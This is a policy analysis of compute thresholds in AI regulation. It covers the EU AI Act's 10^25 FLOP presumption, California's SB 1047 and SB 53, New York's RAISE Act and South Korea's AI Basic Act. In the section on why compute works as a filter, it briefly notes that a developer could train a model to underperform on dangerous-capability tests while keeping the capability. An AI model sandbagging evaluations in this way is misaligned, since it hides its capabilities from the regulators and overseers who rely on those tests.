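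In its work with companies that have signed the code, the Commission treats the pace of development as something to forecast. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal for providers to estimate when their future models may exceed the highest systemic risk tier reached by their existing models. The Commission is also considering combining forecasts from across the industry, including those of compute capacity. Officials want these figures so they can anticipate developments, though the figures would also be useful to anyone designing a growth limit.

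### The negotiation of autumn 2023

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no compute threshold. It regulated AI according to use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and its drafters mostly had in mind systems built for one task. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how ChatGPT disrupted this approach. The Council adopted its negotiating position on December 6, 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, and left most details on general-purpose systems for later. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and asked for much more, including independent experts to help identify risks in foundation models. The Commission, Parliament and Council then had to agree on one text in closed meetings called trilogues.

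In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the rules for foundation models. They circulated a joint paper arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models' developers to codes of conduct, which would initially carry no sanctions. France and Germany hoped that their young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, would compete with the American laboratories. According to Kutterer, whether to regulate model providers was one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the trilogues.

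The argument that autumn was over whether to impose binding duties on models or hardly any. A limit on how fast companies could scale would have been far stricter than anything Parliament had asked for, and three of the Union's largest member states were already resisting a duty to assess risks. A negotiator who privately favored a growth limit would therefore have had good reason not to mention it.

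The best document from this period is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated November 28. Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, wrote it to get a new mandate from the other governments before the final trilogue on December 6. In it, Spain assured them that the model rules contained "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice. The three governments had therefore won codes as a way to comply with the law, but not to replace it.

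An annex to the note sets out the compromise article by article, and its compute presumption starts at 10^26, the figure in the order that President Biden had signed four weeks earlier. The differences from the adopted Act are informative:

| Subject | Presidency draft, November 28, 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Wide business use | 10,000 business users in the EU were enough to bring a model in | One of the factors in Annex XIII |
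| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk only |
| Changing the threshold | Implementing act, with a larger role for member states | Delegated act, open to objection by Parliament or Council |
| Limit on size or growth of training | None | None |

The presidency asked the governments whether they could accept the scheme, whether codes of practice might cover measurements of energy consumption, and whether to exempt open-source models that posed no systemic risk. It did not ask about limits on training. The energy question came closest to addressing the scale of computing, but it concerned only measurement.

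Kutterer writes that a non-public text from the Commission also guided the agreement. The presidency distributed another compromise on December 7, which the French news service Contexte leaked. Kutterer's analysis of that version gives the figure as 10^25. The number therefore seems to have dropped tenfold in the nine days after the presidency's note. Negotiators announced a deal on December 8 and spent the following weeks on technical drafting.

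### Why 10^25 and not 10^26

No public document records the argument for the lower number. Kutterer reports that negotiators debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousand-fold range. A range that wide suggests they disagreed about which companies to cover rather than the exact point at which models become dangerous.

Kutterer traces the idea of using compute to research on AI governance, and quotes *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 as an example of a simple cutoff. The American figure was therefore public at least two months before Alstott presented it to the Senate. The presidency may have taken it from the paper, from Biden's order or from both.

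The European Commission later explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that the purpose of the 10^25 threshold is "to capture the most advanced models". It said that these models each cost tens of millions of euros to train and that a handful of companies were developing them.

That explanation makes sense because 10^25 was the round number that covered the leading models of the time and almost no others. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which Google announced two days before the deal, were both between 10^25 and 10^26. Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* two days after the deal that GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two others were above 10^25. He expected a threshold of 10^24 to cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard as well.

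A change in the duty to evaluate models may also have contributed to the lower threshold. The presidency's draft required every provider to evaluate its model, so GPT-4 would have been tested even with a high threshold for the extra duties. The final deal required evaluation only for models with systemic risk. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26, no known model would have been subject to that requirement when the Act began. Lowering it looks like part of a bargain that relieved smaller developers, including European ones, of the duty to evaluate but kept it for OpenAI and Google. This is an inference from two drafts, and no participant's account confirms it.

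The United States and the EU therefore probably used similar thresholds for different purposes. The White House wanted warning of the next generation of models, while the EU wanted to impose duties on the strongest models already in use and set its threshold just below the compute used to train them.

In his statement, Hacker criticized the deal as too weak. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act and to require adversarial testing for all foundation models. He also recommended banning developers from releasing capable open-source models for download, starting at about 10^23 FLOP. He did not ask for a limit on training, and he called for billions of euros of public money for European AI, including computing infrastructure. The EU later pursued this goal with its plans for AI "gigafactories". Wanting stricter rules for models is consistent with wanting more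 compute to train them, and the combination seems to have been common in Brussels.

Neither the presidency's note nor Kutterer's account mentions a proposal to restrict the growth of training compute. The note, an internal document marked for limited distribution, covers the disputed points in detail, so it would probably have included any serious proposal on growth still under discussion in late November. The evidence is weaker for earlier weeks and for the Commission's own drafting, which remains unpublished.

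### A law about products on the market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market so that companies don't face 27 different national laws. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the first purposes listed in the opening article are to improve the functioning of the internal market and to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Safety requirements fit those aims because buyers want products they can trust, but slowing the whole technology down would be hard to reconcile with promoting its uptake.

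Still, Article 114 does not rule out prohibitions. The EU has used it to ban a type of oral tobacco in most member states, and the Court of Justice upheld that ban in 2004. The AI Act also forbids some uses of AI. Lawmakers could have tried to ban the sale in the EU of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, with the limit rising each year. The Court might have struck down such a ban as disproportionate, but the legal basis alone can't explain why nobody seems to have proposed one.

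The form of the law probably had more influence. Carey and Kutterer point out that the Act follows the EU's product safety system, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. Legislators set essential requirements, standards bodies fill in the technical detail, and manufacturers show that their products meet the requirements before selling them. The system assesses one product at a time and doesn't limit how much more powerful the next one may be.

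When negotiators needed a separate regime for general-purpose models, they borrowed from two recent laws on internet companies. Kutterer compares the two tiers of duties to the Digital Services Act, under which all online platforms have some obligations and very large ones have more. The right to contest the presumption resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant "gatekeeper" companies. The Digital Services Act also uses a fixed number to define size. A platform counts as very large once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it then takes on extra duties but remains free to grow. EU officials were thus already used to regulating size by adding supervision above a threshold, and they applied the same approach to compute.

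Because the Act regulates products, it also leaves out much of training. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, explains that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that. A laboratory in California that trains a huge model and keeps it for internal use has no duties as a provider under these rules. A growth limit attached to the Act would have had the same gap. It could have kept oversized models off the EU market, but developers would have continued training them wherever they had chips.

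### How the Commission counts compute

Under the recital, the total includes all compute used on activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. Suppose a company uses 8×10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2×10^24 on generating training text with another model, and 1×10^24 on fine-tuning. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP is above it. Compute that the finished model uses to answer questions does not count.

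The Commission detailed the method in guidelines adopted on July 18, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines also use compute to define general-purpose models. The indicative criterion is 10^23 FLOP together with an ability to generate text, images or video, though a model built for one narrow task can fall outside the definition even if it used more compute. The Commission's Joint Research Centre brought together a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and their work informed the guidelines (European Commission, 2025).

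Providers can count operations from the model or from the hardware, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats the guidelines' worked example of each method. The first model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion word fragments. At six operations per parameter for each fragment, its training took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold for a general-purpose model. The second was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and its total in the guidelines is 6.5×10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations of the relevant kind per second, so the example assumes the chips ran at roughly half their top speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours, or 24 days on 10,000 chips.

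Thousands of businesses fine-tune models they did not create, so modified models need a separate rule. Under the guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Almost no one who adapts a model for customer service or legal research uses anywhere near that much compute. The rule spares small companies much paperwork, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence from GPT-5 that a modest amount of well-chosen post-training can add a lot of capability.

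Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that companies should estimate a large run's total compute before starting it and notify the Commission if the estimate meets the threshold, so notification may be due well before training ends. The AI Office reasons that developers allocate their chips in advance and so know roughly how much compute a run will use. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, proposed setting the trigger at the point when a company commits resources to pre-training.

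A regulator would also need this kind of early notice to enforce a growth limit. The Commission will often know about a very large training run while it is under way or even before it begins, but the threshold gives it no power to postpone the run or ask for a smaller one.

### Criticism of the line, and attempts to move it

Carey makes the fullest case that the figure is arbitrary, calling the threshold an "empty formula-like obscurity", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He argues that a model below 10^25 can pose a systemic risk if companies build it into critical infrastructure, while one above it may pose none. He also argues that the number is based on the performance of past models, so each revision will be too, and that no one can tell from the number which risks the law is supposed to prevent.

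CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that thresholds based on compute alone are a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technical method. The presidency had described its compromise to the other governments as "technology-neutral". CERRE has the stronger argument, since a rule that counts floating-point operations depends on how developers build AI today. Kutterer predicted in January 2024 that the threshold would gradually become outdated as smaller models trained on more and better data overtook larger ones.

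The Commission describes the figure as a first approximation that can be corrected. Providers can contest the presumption, officials can designate smaller models, and the European Commission (2025) lists the threshold among the few parts of the Act that it can amend without the full legislative procedure. These provisions fairly answer the complaint that compute is an imperfect measure, because they allow for its errors. Carey also overstates the uncertainty for companies. A developer may not know what "systemic risk" will come to mean, but it can tell quite accurately whether its own run will pass 10^25. How well the provisions answer the complaint that the threshold looks backward, though, depends on how readily the Commission uses its powers.

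Updating the threshold has been slow so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Erben and colleagues suggested a standing procedure of regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, which would make the fixed threshold behave more like a relative one.

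In February 2026, an internal Commission note made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That weakens the Commission's defense of the threshold, because better criteria were supposed to make up for its crudeness. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

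A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the Act that summer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The package did not change Article 51, and the Commission's text, consolidated to July 27, 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal for a different figure.

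## California's SB 1047 and the laws that kept its threshold

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill took its threshold of 10^26 operations from the federal executive order but would have imposed much heavier duties on developers above it. They would have had to plan for catastrophic harm before training a model, and could have faced penalties for planning badly. The governor vetoed the bill that September, but lawmakers in California, New York and South Korea have since put the same number into law.

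### A compute test and a cost test

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

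Besides exempting small companies, the cost test would have raised the combined threshold as computing got cheaper, even though the compute figure was fixed. At the chip speed in the EU guidelines' worked example, 10^26 operations take about 57 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. A run of that size costs $100 million if cloud companies charge about $1.75 per chip-hour. At any lower price, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill. If the price halved from $1.75, the smallest covered run would double to 2×10^26 operations.

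The bill also required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed likely to cause serious harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force.

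The agency had no power over the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. It could therefore raise the compute threshold freely, but lowering it could add only models that cost at least $100 million to train. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi emphasized, for the benefit of smaller developers, that covering them would take another law. The agency could also decide only which models the bill covered, so it could not have set a maximum model size.

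### How the definition changed

The early versions of the bill would have moved the threshold in the opposite direction. According to the law firm Benesch, the February text focused on models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, reports that the March 20 version also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

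That clause fixed the level of capability and let the amount of compute vary. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance each year, the clause would have covered models trained with about 5×10^25 operations in 2025 and 2.5×10^25 in 2026. This would have accounted for algorithmic progress, which a plain compute threshold ignores, but it would have made it less certain which models the law covered. Committee staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. By June 5, amendments had removed the performance clause and added the $100 million test, which would raise the effective compute threshold as chips became cheaper.

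The agency's power to update the figures came from the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, explained that a threshold of 10^26 operations could prove too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe. Or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, and testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years, when others had used 10^27, 10^28 or 10^29.

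The same analysis put the best models of the day at about 10^25. Reaching 10^29 in five years would take growth of about 6.3-fold a year, faster than the trend Epoch AI has measured. Committee staff thus expected very rapid growth, and they responded by making the definition adjustable, partly so that the new oversight office wouldn't have too many models to deal with.

Staff were less comfortable with the fine-tuning figure. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion word fragments, but OpenAI's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one part in 65 million, could start to change a model's behavior. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for modified copies until someone else had used almost a third of the bill's training compute threshold to fine-tune them. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety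 across such a wide range of fine-tuning. The final bill kept the figure of 3×10^25 operations and added the $10 million test.

### Duties before training and before release

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a redacted safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar severity. Before using the model for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and add safeguards. The bill prohibited use or release if an unreasonable risk remained.

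The bill would have required companies to have outside auditors check their compliance every year from 2026, to have a senior executive sign an annual statement, and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

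If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost test, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and order a company to stop the violation.

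Some of these provisions could have prevented a model from being built. Under the March version, a developer that couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities in advance could not train the model while an unreasonable risk remained. The final bill dropped that rule but still required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing an unreasonably dangerous model. As in the EU, the restriction in both versions depended on what a particular model might do, and neither limited how fast a company could scale. The Assembly committee told members that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold".

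The bill even tried to make computing power easier to get, with plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups access to machines they couldn't afford.

In the committee papers, Senate staff quoted the 2023 pause letter at length to show why the state should act early. The extract included OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and the Assembly analysis reproduced the passage in June. The other drafting records don't mention growth limits. This is a small exception, because staff used the letter as evidence that prominent people were worried, and neither committee returned to the suggestion when it discussed the threshold.

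The quotation appeared twice in members' hearing papers, which rules out the explanation that nobody involved in California had come across the idea of a growth limit. But the quotation isn't evidence that anyone considered such a limit for the bill and rejected it, since a serious proposal would probably have left more of a trace in the state's records.

### Lobbying and votes

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. They argued mainly that AI companies had strong commercial reasons to neglect catastrophic risks, and that the bill required little beyond what the leading companies had already promised. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stressed that only an extremely small group of developers would have to comply, and that many of them already tested for dangerous capabilities.

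The California Chamber of Commerce led the industry coalition against SB 1047, which the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year and that size was a poor measure of risk, since a small malicious model could do more harm than a large responsible one. It also objected to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models, saying this would discourage developers from releasing models openly.

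The prediction about obsolescence was close. xAI released Grok-3, which exceeded 10^26, about ten months after the April hearing. But Wiener had told the Senate committee that he chose the figure because it was larger than any existing training run, and that nobody could rule out dangerous capabilities in the next generation of models without testing them. Because the threshold was meant for that next generation, Grok-3 crossing it would have been a sign that the bill was starting to work as planned.

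The Chamber of Commerce had a better argument against an exemption in the early text. A developer could avoid most of the duties by establishing that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but had to establish this before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee agreed that this made little sense and removed the exemption. It also clarified that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, which answered part of the open-source complaint.

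The AI companies were divided. In August, OpenAI came out against the bill, while Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on August 28 and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though amendments had relaxed the central duty from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". The bill still had comfortable majorities in both houses, but the governor vetoed it on September 29.

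### The veto and the argument about size

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The bill also applied regardless of whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

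Newsom was right that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. That gap justifies adding a rule for small specialized models, as the 2023 executive order did with its lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but it is a weak reason to leave the largest models without a rule. Judging models by their actual risk also requires somebody to test them, and a law has to specify which developers must do the testing. SB 1047 used compute to identify those developers and then made its prohibition on release depend on how dangerous the model appeared, which was closer to what Newsom asked for than his message suggests.

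The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued in comments the following April that regulators need some threshold but any threshold will become obsolete, so the law should make it easy to update. SB 1047 had a procedure for updating its threshold every year.

Newsom's argument is more convincing as a point about proportion. If developers who cross a threshold only have to file a report, a badly placed threshold wastes some staff time. SB 1047 attached audits, penalties and a possible ban on release, so mistakes would have been more serious. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold and much lighter duties, which suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to the consequences SB 1047 attached to it. He may also have changed his mind after reading the expert report he commissioned.

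On the same reasoning, Newsom's objection would count more heavily against a growth limit. Under SB 1047, a developer whose large model turned out to be harmless could have tested it and released it. Under a growth limit, the developer couldn't have trained the model at all, so no test could have shown it was harmless. Neither rule would have covered small dangerous models. A supporter of growth limits could reply that they are meant to give society more time, and that this works if compute drives progress in general, even if it is a poor guide to the danger of individual models. That is a reasonable answer, but Newsom was discussing a different aim. He wrote that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself", treating the speed of AI development as something for the law to follow.

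### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in June 2025, largely supported the approach to choosing which models to regulate that Newsom had criticized. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the group considered training compute perhaps the "most attractive option" and warned that relying on company features, such as number of employees, could miss important developers.

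The group didn't think compute was enough by itself. It pointed to the EU's use of other criteria alongside its 10^25 threshold, and recommended that governments be able to change both the numbers and the choice of measure. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the draft, also preferred compute to company-level thresholds for now, but wanted the report to emphasize updating more.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed part of this advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis, explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers," who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize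 their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report. Both groups must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

The revenue test only determines how much a developer has to do, and a start-up with little revenue is still covered once it exceeds 10^26 operations. So although the test resembles the company-level threshold that the working group had warned against, it avoids the group's main worry, that an important developer could be left out of a law because the company was small.

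SB 53 made the 10^26 threshold harder to update than it would have been under SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In the final version, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and legislators have to pass a new law to act on them. This is well short of what the working group and the Institute for Law & AI had in mind.

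Legislators also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on September 13. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

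The September analysis also cited an international expert report's forecast that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as in 2023, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030. Legislators had this forecast when they voted for a law that requires companies to describe how they handle the risks.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends that choice. It argues that early rules may be ineffective because AI changes so quickly, while late ones may leave society exposed, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. This is a sensible use for an imprecise threshold if companies have to report the right things. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, which Wiener called a mistake. The gap likely came from legislators narrowing several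 kinds of reportable incident to those causing death or injury, and not from the compute threshold.

### New York and South Korea

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Know The Tech's *New York's RAISE Act*, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, thresholds much like those in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill too broad and not specific enough. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, SB 53. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its wording from SB 53 and kept some of New York's provisions.

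Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended law keeps the 10^26 threshold, adopts California's two tiers, and replaces the cost test with a revenue test. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

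In South Korea, the AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026, along with a government decree that fills in its details. The decree sets the compute threshold, and Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that systems trained with at least 10^26 operations in total count as "high-performance AI". Their operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report these measures to the government. The law firm Baker Botts notes that a draft safety notice combined the compute figure with other risk-based criteria.

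Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that Korean officials described these as the first legal safety duties for frontier AI anywhere. That claim is hard to reconcile with the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. ITIF, a Washington think tank, criticized the compute threshold as a blunt tool in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and argued for oversight based on how systems perform. Its argument resembles Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

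| Law | Compute threshold | Test of cost or company size | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26; at least 3×10^25 for fine-tuning | Compute cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | A state agency, every year from 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | The legislature, after yearly advice | In force |
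| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue test modeled on California's | The legislature; a state office writes detailed rules | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | None for the compute threshold | The government, by amending the decree | In force |

### Why later drafters kept 10^26

The threshold was originally justified as being above every existing model, but that was no longer true when most of these laws passed. xAI had already exceeded it by September 2025, when California's legislature passed SB 53. The threshold now identified developers already at the frontier, which was closer to the purpose of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

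Drafters had practical reasons to keep the federal threshold. Senate staff noted in 2024 that SB 1047 used it, so a company that tracked its compute for the federal government could have used the same records to comply with California's rules. South Korea's government explained its choice partly by citing overseas practice, including the American standard of 10^26. President Trump had revoked the federal order by then, but California had since enacted the same figure.

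New York amended its law to make it consistent with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed Hochul's concerns by aligning the two laws. Federal politics probably added to the pressure. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) points out that Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. When states use the same definitions, it is harder to object that companies face a patchwork of rules.

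Drafters would also have needed a reason to choose another figure. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 or at an alternative such as 3×10^26, and copying the existing number let drafters avoid reopening the question. The revenue tests made the number easier to keep, because legislators could use them to spare smaller companies the heaviest duties without changing the compute figure.

Legislators who copied the number also copied the kind of rule that came with it. A legislator in Albany or Seoul could start from a working definition of a frontier developer and a list of duties that governments had already negotiated with industry. No jurisdiction had enacted a limit on compute growth that they could adapt. To write one, they would have had to invent the baseline, the yearly allowance and the means of enforcement, and then defend all three against the companies that had fought SB 1047.

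California is now moving beyond disclosure. In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and kill switches (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill he vetoed had included some form of both. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have gone further by introducing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). The bill's supporters call its measures "speed limits".

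## The technical case for thresholds and the demands of a growth limit

Legislators who copied the 10^26 threshold also accepted the technical judgment that training compute is a good way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended that judgment in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). The paper came out after President Biden's order and the EU deal, so it can't have influenced either, but it explains well why a regulator would want to count compute. Much of what it says would also help a regulator run a growth limit.

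### Why compute works as a first filter

A regulator has to decide which models to examine before examining any of them. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a government can require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

Compute is also easy to measure and fairly hard to fake. A developer can choose flattering benchmarks, or train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test while keeping the capability. But a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the customer's data or model design.

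Finally, compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100. Few start-ups or university groups spend that much, so most of them fall below thresholds set at these levels. This protection fades over time because the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive safety tests for every new model, which the largest companies could afford much more easily than start-ups could.

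Heim and Koessler compared several alternatives. User numbers are available only after release, and capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. *Effective compute* adjusts training compute for better methods by estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. It may be a better measure of progress, but researchers don't agree on which performance to compare or when to measure it, and an outsider may need a company's secrets to check the result. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet.

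### What compute should not decide

They also set firm limits on using compute as a measure of risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, and more capable models usually pose more risk. Each link is loose, so the connection between compute and risk is looser still. They wanted a threshold to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions that a company could drop if its model proved harmless. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needed. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a screening level before starting a full risk assessment.

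Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, applied the same reasoning to high-stakes decisions, including whether to start a large training run. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate AI's risks that well, so they recommended relying mainly on capability tests for now. They thought compute was too far removed from actual harm to be used to set the conditions for going ahead.

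A growth limit would do what they advised against, and this is probably the best technical argument for preferring a threshold. Like Newsom's objection to SB 1047, the argument is less decisive if the aim is to slow a whole industry. A fishing quota, for example, can keep a boat in port even if no one has shown that its catch would do harm, because the quota protects the total stock.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

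Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute was a poor choice even for a filter. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models, and Cohere presented the argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerned small models catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters easily beat another with 176 billion. Many of these gains came from better data, fine-tuning and tools such as search, which added little training compute. Hooker also argued that scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text but are much less reliable for predicting when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. Without reliable predictions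 of that kind, nobody can say whether 10^26 is the right threshold.

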